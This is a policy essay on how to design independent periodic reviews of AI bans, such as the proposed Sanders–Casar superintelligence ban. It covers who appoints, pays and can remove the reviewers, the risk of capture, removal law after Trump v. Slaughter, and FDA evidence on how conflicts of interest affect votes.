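# Designing independent periodic reviews of AI restrictions

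## What a review of an AI restriction is for

A periodic review of an AI restriction is a scheduled re-examination of a law or treaty that bans or caps some kind of artificial intelligence. The reviewers come from outside the agency that enforces the restriction, and they report on whether it should stay as it is, change or end. Governments have ordered similar reviews of bans on human cloning, genetically modified crops and research that makes viruses more dangerous, and the International Whaling Commission did the same for its moratorium on commercial whaling. Few such reviews exist for AI so far. The European Commission must review the EU's short list of banned AI practices once a year. The much broader bans on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work) are still only proposals.

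A ban that broad needs definitions, thresholds, penalties and an enforcer. Together these make up a restriction regime, which is the laws or treaty rules that ban or cap a kind of AI and the bodies that enforce them. Most proposals would leave alone tool AI, meaning AI built for bounded tasks under human direction, such as a program that screens X-rays. When Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, Casar said it would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

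A review clause is the provision that orders a review and sets its timing, members, question and effect. The people who carry out the review are the review body. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, without requiring a review. S. 2938, a US bill from September 2025, contains a sunset clause. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, describes the bill's evaluation program for advanced AI as running for seven years unless Congress renews it. The U.S. Senate text also forbids anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without meeting the bill's duties for developers, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Drafters have to be careful when they combine a sunset clause with a prohibition like this, because if the program lapsed and the prohibition remained, developers would have to comply with a program that no longer existed, and a court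 would have to decide whether the prohibition no longer applied or now covered every advanced AI system.

Reviewers consider whether a restriction should still exist, while enforcers take it as given and check whether a particular company has broken it. The two are easy to confuse, partly because officials call both "review". In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the published summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar promise "model review processes", but these would have officials check whether a company's AI system was safe to develop and deploy, not whether the ban should continue. An enforcement agency should give evidence to any review because it learns a great deal about the rule it applies, but it is poorly placed to decide the outcome because its budget and staff depend on it.

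A review clause puts a restriction back on the agenda at a known date, with evidence attached. Legislators can repeal a law whenever they like, but repeal needs a sponsor, floor time and a majority, so existing rules tend to stay in force. A scheduled review also gives opponents of the ban a date to organize around, and investors learn that the ban may end, which gives some of them a reason to fund preparations for that day. These drawbacks are probably greater under a treaty, since a state that expects others to withdraw at the next review will want to be ready too. They are decent reasons for long intervals between reviews or for asking a demanding question at each one. They would justify having no review only if the people who wrote the restriction could be confident that they got it right, and with AI they are writing about systems that do not exist yet.

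### Two ways to get it wrong

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the Sanders–Casar bill, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). Reviewers could lift a ban too early and let developers build something that nobody can control, or keep it too long and deprive people of treatments and knowledge that the banned systems would have supplied safely.

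Smaller decisions carry the same two risks. Suppose a law caps training runs, the computations that produce an AI model, at 10^25 arithmetic operations. Reviewers might raise the cap too soon or keep it low for too long. Training methods improve, so a run of fixed size tends to yield a more capable system each year. A cap that was about right when legislators wrote it can therefore become too loose if reviewers leave it unchanged.

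Reviewers can keep a ban too long or lift it too early, and these errors differ most in how easily anyone can undo them. Later reviewers can lift a ban that was kept too long, so the harm is roughly limited to what people lost in the meantime. That loss can still be great, since lifting the ban later does not help patients who died waiting. If reviewers lift a ban too early, restoring it may be impossible. Once copies of a dangerous system are on many machines, a new law will not remove them all, and if the most pessimistic researchers are right, humanity may not survive long enough to pass one. Supporters of bans conclude that reviewers should lean heavily towards caution.

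Opponents reasonably answer that the same reasoning would keep any technology banned forever as long as someone could describe a bad enough outcome. The disagreement then depends on how likely the disaster is without the ban and, as people often overlook, how much the ban reduces that likelihood. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, called a permanent, unilateral American ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". If developers elsewhere would build the same systems a little later, an American ban only delays the systems, and reviewers should credit it only with that delay.

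Lifting a restriction too early would harm the public at large, including people in countries that had no say in the decision. The organized resistance to lifting it comes from a narrower group, made up of campaigners, the legislators who backed the ban, and the agency that exists to enforce it. Some companies also belong to this group, because a firm that sells permitted tool AI or holds one of a few government licenses may profit from a rule that keeps stronger products off the market. On the other side, developers and their investors lose money for as long as the ban lasts, and officials who see AI as a race with China, as President Trump does, think every year of the ban loses ground. Patients and consumers lose out too, but they seldom lobby because they rarely know what they are missing. Both camps therefore have reason to attempt capture, which means steering a public body towards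 one interested party's ends and away from its legal purpose.

A person's employer is a weak guide to which error that person fears. Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on AI's risks, praised the sponsors but, in its chief executive's words to Roll Call, wanted "a more measured approach". Gary Marcus, who urged the Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency, opposes the bill. If a law filled a review body with equal numbers from "industry" and "safety", quite a few members would not hold the views their affiliation suggests.

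### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, would "permanently ban" superintelligence but only "temporarily pause" advanced AI development, according to the September 3 announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, start at once, and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The pause could therefore end once the department was ready, without anyone finding that advanced AI had become safe. These conditions also give whoever controls hiring and rulemaking some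 control over the end date. A hostile Congress could prolong the pause by keeping the department understaffed, whether or not it supported the pause, and an administration in a hurry could fill the posts, issue minimal rules and declare the pause over.

The sponsors' summary of the ban mentions no review, sunset clause or condition for lifting it. The sponsors define superintelligence in two ways, as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so, and as a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary does include an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts to give the department "independent scientific and technical advice". The board could in principle examine the ban, but this falls well short of a review clause because the summary sets no date or question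 for such an examination, and the board would advise the department responsible for enforcing the ban.

Marcus's central complaint on the day of the announcement, before the sponsors had introduced the bill, was that a permanent ban "could be undone only by an act of Congress". He accepts that a pause may be necessary, even for years, until people understand regulation and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) much better. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill but told the Associated Press only that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

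The sponsors' own justification fits a conditional ban better than a permanent one. In the September 3 announcement, they present the Act as a way of holding AI companies to their word and list promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Each of those promises was conditional. A company that kept its promise would resume work once it had adequate safeguards, but the Act would not allow it to resume, however good the safeguards were.

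The further the ban reaches, the more a later review would have to sort out, and it may reach far. The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Stan describes one of these, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign for the department to watch. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article hostile to the bill but based on its text, describes them as grounds for prohibition. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, lists six, and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The first on the list is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors said in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Taking both statements at face value, Reason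 concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies are already developing. That conclusion holds if a court reads "automate" as loosely as the sponsors used it.

The department could finish its rules, end the pause and start issuing charters, and any system with a listed trait would still be illegal. A review of the pause alone would leave that ban unexamined. The ban may also cover some tool AI. Roll Call lists "uplift" in the design of chemical or biological weapons among the traits, and a model built to find new drugs may well have enough chemistry in its training to raise the question of whether it provides such uplift.

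In November 2026, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Reason reports that he wants to stop it from going ahead unchecked "until we have better control on the situation". This proposal at least includes a condition, though someone would have to decide what counts as better control and when it has been achieved.

In March 2026, Sanders introduced a U.S. Senate (2026) bill to stop the construction of new data centers until Congress enacts legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI. The clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* keeps the moratorium in place until such a law "expressly terminates" it. This exit is harder to use than ordinary repeal might suggest, because even a thorough AI safety law would leave the moratorium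 in place unless it expressly ended it.

### Bans with conditions attached

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, has worked out more of the details than the American legislators have. In 2025 its technical governance team published a proposed international agreement, alongside a separate draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, and verify compliance by tracking AI chips. Across the two texts, the restrictions would not expire, but the parties would hold a review conference every three years, and the team tentatively suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions. A majority of the governing council could change the numerical thresholds, but any single party could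 block an amendment.

To critics of the plan, unlimited duration combined with a veto looks like a ban that nobody could ever end. Defenders reply that the governing council can change the rules. Each side seems to be right about a different part of the plan. A council majority can raise the cap on training runs as far as it likes, without waiting for a conference. But the treaty itself can change only if every party agrees, and a state that was behind in AI might well prefer to keep everyone stopped. The council is also free to leave a threshold unexamined for twenty years, so the scheduled conference is needed to make somebody review it.

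A review conference in this sense is a meeting of governments, so the states that made the rule would be judging it with their own companies and rivals in mind. Independence would have to come from somewhere else, such as an outside panel reporting to the conference. Meeting every three years may also be too slow. Reason cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of the use of AI in research. The period from March 2024 to that estimate is shorter than the gap between two conferences.

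The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal organized by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Both conditions have to hold, so either scientists or the public could keep the ban in force alone. This is clear enough as a political demand, but a law would also have to specify which scientists count (many of the best informed work for companies that want to build superintelligence), how much dissent is compatible with a consensus, and whether a poll, a legislative vote or a referendum measures public support. The public might also withhold its support for reasons unconnected with safety, such as jobs, and reviewers would need to know whether that is a legitimate ground for keeping a safety ban.

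Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has proposed wording that leaves the decision to a regulator, and Marcus recommends it to Sanders and Casar as a model. It would still allow narrow tools, as well as systems well below the current frontier in software development, cyber and autonomous capabilities. Developers could build anything stronger only after demonstrating "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. Marcus likes the incentive this gives companies to meet the standard. But the authority would approve individual systems without anyone re-examining the standard itself. If "high assurance" turned out to be unattainable for any system, or too easy to fake, the authority would keep applying it until some other body questioned it. A regime like Aguirre's would therefore still need a review clause,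 and reviewers would have to say, among other things, where the "current frontier" now lies.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that usually opposes restrictions on new technology, objects to such bans on the broader ground that they sacrifice the benefits of advanced AI. Supporters of a ban can answer that tool AI would still deliver most of those benefits, and the disagreement depends partly on whether that is true. If narrow medical models can do nearly everything for patients that a superintelligent researcher could, patients lose little from a long ban. Otherwise, they lose more with each renewal, and a review limited to danger will miss that loss.

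### What a drafter has to decide

The drafter of a review law must first decide who appoints the reviewers, who pays them, and whether anyone can dismiss them over their findings. If the law leaves all of this to the head of the agency that enforces the restriction, the reviewers will lack most of the independence the law promised. The drafter must also decide who may serve as a reviewer. This is difficult because the researchers who understand frontier systems best tend to have worked for the companies that build them, while people with no stake in the outcome may not understand the evidence.

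The wording of a review's question can decide the answer in advance. Honest reviewers will say for a long time that superintelligence has not been proven safe, but they might also say that it has not been proven dangerous. The question therefore sets the burden of proof, which determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Some laws go further and set a one-way test, which can lead to more restriction but not less, or the reverse. A ban that works also limits the evidence available, because it prevents people from building the systems whose behavior reviewers would most like to study.

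ITIF's objection raises the separate question of whether reviewers must report forgone benefits, the gains people would have had if the law had allowed the technology. A drafter who requires this can also ask reviewers to compare those benefits with the protection the restriction provides. One way is to calculate a break-even probability, which is the reduction in the chance of disaster at which the restriction's expected protection equals its cost.

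Reviews also differ in legal force. Legislators may ignore the findings of an advisory review. A duty to respond obliges the government to answer each finding publicly, with reasons, by a deadline, but leaves it free to disagree. The findings of a binding review change the law unless someone acts to stop them. Whatever the drafter chooses, the clause needs a default rule for what happens to the restriction if the review is late, deadlocked or ignored. Without one, a ban in an ordinary statute with no end date continues, and those who want to keep it can do so by making sure the review never finishes.

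## Who appoints, pays and can remove the reviewers

Anyone who wants a review to reach a particular finding can try to choose reviewers who will reach it. If that fails, they can dismiss reviewers who displease them, cut the budget, or supply the staff who write the first draft. Whoever writes the rules for the review has to guard against all of these methods, because blocking one does little if the others remain available.

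A single minister can appoint reviewers quickly, and voters know whom to blame for a bad choice. But this arrangement is also the easiest to capture, because a lobbyist needs to persuade only one person. Legislators can instead divide the appointments among several people. When the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, it let the secretary of defense appoint two members, the secretary of commerce one, and the senior Republicans and Democrats on six congressional committees the other twelve. A law can also require the appointers to agree on every member, as all the states had to for the Australian cloning review. Requiring unanimity keeps out partisans, but it lets one unwilling state hold up the whole review.

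Outside institutions, such as a national academy of sciences or a senior court, are less exposed to electoral politics, but some may have ties to the AI industry, which funds a good deal of academic computer science. Under the US Constitution, only the president, courts and heads of departments may appoint officials who exercise significant federal authority, so an academy or a congressional leader can appoint members of an advisory body but not of one with the power to make decisions.

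### How much splitting the appointments helps

Suppose an interested party captures any given appointer with probability 0.3, a captured appointer always picks a captured reviewer, and a panel of five decides by majority. If one appointer fills all the seats, the panel is captured 30% of the time. If five appointers fill one seat each and are captured independently, the party must capture at least three of them to control the panel. There are ten possible sets of three, so the probability of capturing exactly three is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or about 13.2%. The probability is 2.8% for exactly four and 0.2% for all five. The total is about 16%, a little over half the risk with one appointer.

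| Chance of capturing each appointer | One appointer fills all seats | Three appointers, one seat each | Five appointers, one seat each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 68% |

If each appointer has a 0.6 chance of siding with the interested party, a split panel does worse than a single appointer. On average, three of the five appointers will side with that party, which is already a majority. At 0.3 the average is one and a half, so the party needs luck to reach three. Adding appointers reduces the role of luck, which makes a captured majority more likely at 0.6 and less likely at 0.3. A drafter who suspects that most of the plausible appointers already lean one way would do better to look for a single trustworthy one.

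The gain also depends on the appointers being independent, and I would expect real ones to fall well short of that.

Suppose that half the time a single event, such as an election that gives one party the presidency and both chambers of Congress, determines whether all five appointers are captured, and that the rest of the time their chances of capture are independent. Each appointer still has a 30% chance of capture, but the panel's risk rises from 16% to 23%. If the appointers are always captured together, the panel's risk is 30%, the same as with a single appointer. A president, a Senate majority leader and a House speaker from the same party come close to this. An opposition leader, a court and a scientific academy would at least have different weaknesses.

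These figures account for capture by only one side, but an AI ban has both organized supporters and organized opponents. If each camp has a 0.15 probability of capturing any given appointer, a panel chosen by a single appointer is captured 30% of the time. With five independent appointers, one of the camps captures a majority only about 5% of the time, because the two camps' influence partly cancels out.

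Requiring a supermajority makes it harder for one camp to force a recommendation through, but easier for it to block one. If each of five members again has a 0.3 probability of belonging to the camp, and a recommendation needs four votes, the chance that the camp can force one through drops to 3%. But two members can now block a recommendation, and the camp will hold at least two seats 47% of the time. If a ban continues unless the reviewers recommend a change, such a rule mostly helps those who want to keep the ban.

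### The vaccine committee

These calculations assume that reviewers keep their seats once appointed. Members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which has advised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964, had no such guarantee. The committee is formally advisory, but control of it is valuable because insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to patients.

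On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee and announced the first replacements two days later. More followed in September and in January and February 2026. The usual selection process took about two years and included a wide call for candidates and a review by a steering committee. In his *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), federal judge Brian Murphy concluded that the new process had taken less than four months, even on the most generous view.

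The new committee voted three times in 2025 for changes that doctors' groups later challenged. In June it recommended that flu shots stop containing thimerosal, a preservative. In September it voted to replace the routine recommendation for the COVID vaccine with an individual decision between patient and doctor. In December it voted 8 to 3 to make hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, an individual decision for infants whose mothers test negative. The CDC put all three changes into effect. Kennedy's department also bypassed the committee. In May 2025, before the dismissals, Kennedy changed the COVID recommendations for children and pregnant women without consulting it. In January 2026 the department cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from seventeen to eleven on the advice of three other health officials rather than the committee.

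The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on March 16, 2026, Murphy ruled that they were likely to win. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires an advisory committee to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents and the work it has to do. Murphy found that at most six of the fifteen members then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines. He suspended thirteen appointments and the January schedule. He also suspended every vote the reconstituted committee had taken, according to BioWorld's *Judge pauses Kennedy’s changes to ACIP, vaccine schedules*.

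The order did not bring back the 17 dismissed members, so the committee had almost nobody left. The Department of Justice complained in its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (June 2026) that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". The complaint had some merit. According to ARY News' *COVID shots, newer vaccines in limbo*, the work on hold included an inquiry into whether people could have fewer HPV shots without losing protection against cervical cancer, and newly approved vaccines risked reaching the market without a recommendation.

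The government appealed only the part of the ruling that suspended the thirteen members. At a hearing on October 6, 2026, its lawyer asked the appeals court to lift that suspension so that Kennedy could reconstitute the committee. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the chief judge, David Barron, doubted whether Murphy had explained the legal basis for blocking the appointees. By then the committee had canceled two meetings and seemed likely to cancel a third.

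A short statutory phrase about balance gave a court something to enforce. A federal regulation had also required each committee to have a written plan for balanced membership, but the executive branch removed that requirement in December 2025, during the lawsuit. Qualifications for reviewers of an AI ban should therefore be in the statute, along with the right to sue over a breach. The medical groups had standing, meaning a concrete enough injury to bring the case, and Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) ties this to their removal from the committee's working groups. Patients who might have benefited from a banned AI system, or citizens worried about its release, could find it harder to show such an injury.

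The ruling came discouragingly late, nine months after the dismissals, and the CDC had acted on three votes by then. A court can suspend a vaccine schedule and restore the old one. But if a packed panel had lifted a ban on dangerous AI systems, and developers had released one during those nine months, a court could have done little to reverse that.

### A board without a quorum

Kennedy replaced the people he dismissed, but a government that just wants less scrutiny can leave the seats empty. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created after the September 11 attacks, examines whether US counterterrorism programs respect privacy and civil liberties. On paper, it has many of the protections a drafter might choose. Its five members need Senate confirmation and serve staggered six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Board needs a quorum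 of three members to act.

In January 2025 the White House asked the board's three Democrats to resign and dismissed them when they refused. One seat was already vacant, so only one member, Beth Williams, a Republican, remained. The board could no longer open investigations or adopt reports as a board.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The third, the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, had only days of her term left. The statute did not expressly limit removal, but in May 2025 the federal judge Reggie Walton ruled for LeBlanc and Felten, reasoning that Congress could not have meant the president to dismiss at will the members of a board it had created to oversee the executive branch. He also noted that the board's work is to investigate and advise. The government appealed, and in July 2025 the appeals court suspended Walton's order, which kept both men out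 of office during the appeal.

The rule on party balance did not help, and in a way it made the board easier to disable, because it made clear which members a president would want to remove. Vacancies can also disable the board without any dismissals. It lacked a quorum from early 2017 until October 2018 because members left and nobody replaced them.

When a review body loses its quorum, the restriction or program it was meant to examine continues without scrutiny. A regulator's loss of quorum, by contrast, may protect the public, because the regulator can no longer use its powers against anyone. A drafter could let a review body's remaining members publish findings under their own names, or transfer an appointment to a second authority if the first leaves a seat empty for, say, 60 days. A very low quorum is also risky, because one or two loyal members could then report for the whole body.

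Foreign governments may also rely on the reviewers. When the European Commission decided in 2023 that companies could send Europeans' personal data to the United States, it counted the board's oversight among the safeguards. Parties to an AI treaty that relied on each other's domestic reviewers would run the same risk, and none of them could stop another from emptying its panel.

### What protection from removal US law now allows

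Congress used to protect members of independent agencies by letting the president remove them only for cause, which usually meant "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* quotes the dismissal letters, which described their service as "inconsistent with my administration's priorities". Slaughter's case reached the Supreme Court.

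On June 29, 2026, the court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC's protection was unconstitutional, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove the members of dozens of similar commissions at will. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, predicted "chaos" over questions the majority left open.

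One of those questions, what counts as executive power, matters a great deal for a review body. The majority did not fully define the term, but it held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, for instance by issuing regulations, deciding cases or suing. Reviewers who only study a ban and publish a report do none of this, so there is a respectable argument that Congress can still protect them from removal. That argument is untested, and there is reason for caution. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve.

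Reviewers whose findings changed the law would have much less protection from dismissal. If they could raise a cap on training runs or end a prohibition, a court would very likely treat that as executive power, and the president could dismiss them. The more legal force American drafters give the findings, the less they can protect the reviewers, a trade-off that drafters in other countries may not face.

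In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court upheld the limits on removing Federal Reserve governors because of what it called the Fed's distinct historical tradition. A new AI review body would have no such tradition. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow and based on the administration's failure to let the governor, Lisa Cook, argue her case. A right to a hearing is worth copying wherever removal protection is lawful, because a list of permitted grounds is of limited use if the person doing the dismissing can assert one of them without a hearing.

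The court also did not settle whether Congress may protect "inferior officers" from removal. These officers work under a superior officer, and a department head can appoint them. Older decisions allowed some limits on removing them, but relying on those decisions would mean letting a department head choose the reviewers. That would undermine the reviewers' independence if the department head also enforces the ban.

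The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, is probably a safer place to put an advisory review. Its head serves a single fifteen-year term, and the president acting alone cannot dismiss that person. Congress can do so by joint resolution for listed reasons, so the reviewers would still be subject to political control, but by a body that has many members and acts more slowly. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so the office could run only advisory reviews.

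Congress can also leave the president free to remove reviewers but discourage removals. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, quorum requirements and supermajority votes among the tools still available after *Slaughter*, and warns that the last two can stop a body from acting. Congress could also require advance notice with reasons, though this has worked poorly recently. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation before removing an inspector general, an official who audits a government department from inside. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen without notice. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

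### Terms, money and staff

Staggered terms slow a takeover if the members are hard to remove. With five members on ten-year terms, one ending every two years, a president normally fills two seats in a four-year term and needs a second term to reach a majority. If the president can dismiss members at will, staggering no longer provides this protection. Terms should probably also be non-renewable, since a reviewer who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides it.

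Some laws would assemble a new panel for each review instead. This is cheaper, and appointers can choose members with expertise in the current questions, which matters because AI changes quickly. But every appointment then falls within the same few months, so both camps know when to lobby. A reasonable compromise is a small standing panel with staggered terms that brings in temporary specialists for each review.

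A review body that depends on a yearly budget has to ask legislators for money, and they may dislike its last report. Congress can avoid this by setting aside the full cost of a review before it starts, or by giving the body a permanent source of income. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US financial regulator, gets its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that it needed no more money for the coming quarter. A hostile chair could do the same to a review body with a guaranteed budget, so the money should reach the body without anyone having to request it.

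Staff matter more than their rank suggests, because part-time reviewers can read only some of the evidence and someone else chooses which parts. At ACIP, working groups study the research and draft the wording that the full committee votes on. In the summer of 2025, Kennedy's department changed what the committee saw, without changing who could vote, by removing members of outside medical organizations from the working groups. It called the organizations special interest groups.

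A review body that borrows staff from the agency enforcing an AI ban would have a similar problem, even if everyone were honest, because the staff would later return to managers whose work they had judged. But the agency may employ most of the government's people who can evaluate a frontier model. The best option for a small review body is probably to borrow them for testing, while its own employees choose the questions and write the report.

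### One standing reviewer

Britain has a single reviewer instead of a panel. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, usually a senior barrister working part-time, reports every year on how the main terrorism laws operate. The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for those laws, appoints the reviewer for a renewable term, and the Home Office pays the fees. By the calculation above, this is the worst possible arrangement, with one appointer and one seat, and the appointer is also the minister under review.

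It works better than that suggests, mainly because the reviewer has a high security clearance, reads secret material, and talks to police, intelligence officers, and people whom the police have stopped or detained. The Home Secretary must lay the annual report before Parliament, so a minister cannot suppress a critical one. Reviewers keep their own legal practices and reputations, and do not depend on the post for a career. A single reviewer also cannot deadlock or lose a quorum.

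The post can still be left empty. Max Hill left in October 2018 to become director of public prosecutions, and the government did not appoint his successor, Jonathan Hall, until May 2019. The remit also excludes Prevent, the program meant to stop people from being drawn into terrorism. When Parliament ordered a separate independent review of Prevent in 2019, the government's choice of reviewer became the main controversy. Lord Carlile, a former Independent Reviewer, stepped down after campaigners brought a legal challenge over his past support for the program. Amnesty International, Liberty and other groups did not trust his replacement, William Shawcross, and boycotted the review, which therefore lost their evidence.

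The British reviewer has no legal power to compel testimony, whereas Australia's equivalent, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, can summon witnesses and demand documents. British reviewers have mostly managed without this power because ministers can tell their own officials to cooperate. An AI reviewer would need evidence from private companies, which have trade secrets to protect and a large stake in the result, so it would be a mistake to copy the British model without adding a power to compel evidence.

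The reviewer has influenced the law, but unevenly. Carlile criticized the police for years for overusing a power to stop and search people without suspicion. The government curtailed the power only in 2010, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it. Carlile's successor, David Anderson, had more success with a 2015 report on surveillance, which recommended that judges rather than ministers authorize interception warrants. In 2016, Parliament required approval from both. Anderson also urged the government to narrow the legal definition of terrorism. The Supreme Court cited his concerns about its breadth in 2013, but ministers left the definition unchanged.

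In *Accountability and Review in the Counter-Terrorist State* (2020), the legal scholars Jessie Blackbourn, Fiona de Londras and Lydia Morgan argue that this whole system of review can help hold a government to account, but that much depends on the government's willingness to engage with what reviewers find. Anderson's proposals got a serious hearing in Parliament because he had good access and was respected, but ministers still chose which of them to adopt.

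## Who should sit, and how members' interests affect their votes

Even an independent appointer will struggle to find expert reviewers for an AI ban who have never worked for the companies it restricts. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Many academics also rely on companies for grants or computing time.

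Campaigners for restriction fund experts too, though with far less money. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the call to prohibit superintelligence, also pays for research and PhD fellowships. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI safety researchers depend on funding from organizations like it. A count would be hard to interpret, since some donors also invest in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded the institute and led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021.

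Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would rule out most of the experts, so it matters how much these conflicts change votes. The best evidence comes from medicine, where outside experts have disclosed their interests and voted on the record for decades.

### Financial ties and votes on drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, compared 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011 with the members' reported financial interests. Members with ties only to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the sponsor's favor compared with members without ties. The ratio was 1.16 for members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, which was not a statistically significant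 difference. It was 4.97 for members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone.

If a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way, these ratios imply that a member with an exclusive tie has a 60% chance of voting for the sponsor, and a member who sits on its advisory board has an 83% chance. The pattern could arise because money sways experts or because companies hire experts who already like their products. The cause matters little for predicting votes, but it matters for choosing a remedy, since selling shares will not change an opinion that a member held before buying them.

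The evidence for a contrast between exclusive and broad ties is weaker than it looks. Only one of the two ratios was statistically significant, but judging by the published p-values, chance could easily produce the gap between 1.49 and 1.16. The advisory-board figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 15, also estimated from the p-values. The contrast does get some support from another result in the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), where members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to side with the sponsor than members with no ties.

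In later research, Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, conflicted members were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, found that advisers with industry ties were more favorable to drugs and more skilled, and estimated that removing the ties would change votes only slightly.

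Cochrane's 2020 review *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* pooled four studies of advisory committees. Favorable recommendations were 1.20 times as likely where there were financial conflicts (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.45). Most of the studies in the review had a risk of confounding, for instance from comparing documents about different drugs. I suspect that a typical financial tie shifts a vote a little and that a close, exclusive one might shift it a lot.

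How much this matters to a review depends on how many seats such people hold. Suppose nine reviewers vote independently and those without ties are equally likely to vote either way. If the others have ties as strong as Pham-Kanter estimated, a majority sides with the interested company this often:

| Members with ties, out of nine | Any exclusive tie | Seat on the company's advisory board |
| --- | --- | --- |
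| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 53% | 59% |
| 2 | 55% | 68% |
| 4 | 61% | 84% |

A panel can probably accept one member with a conflict of interest if that person has rare expertise, but accepting four would be reckless. The table also doesn't account for persuasion, and a respected expert may persuade colleagues to vote the same way.

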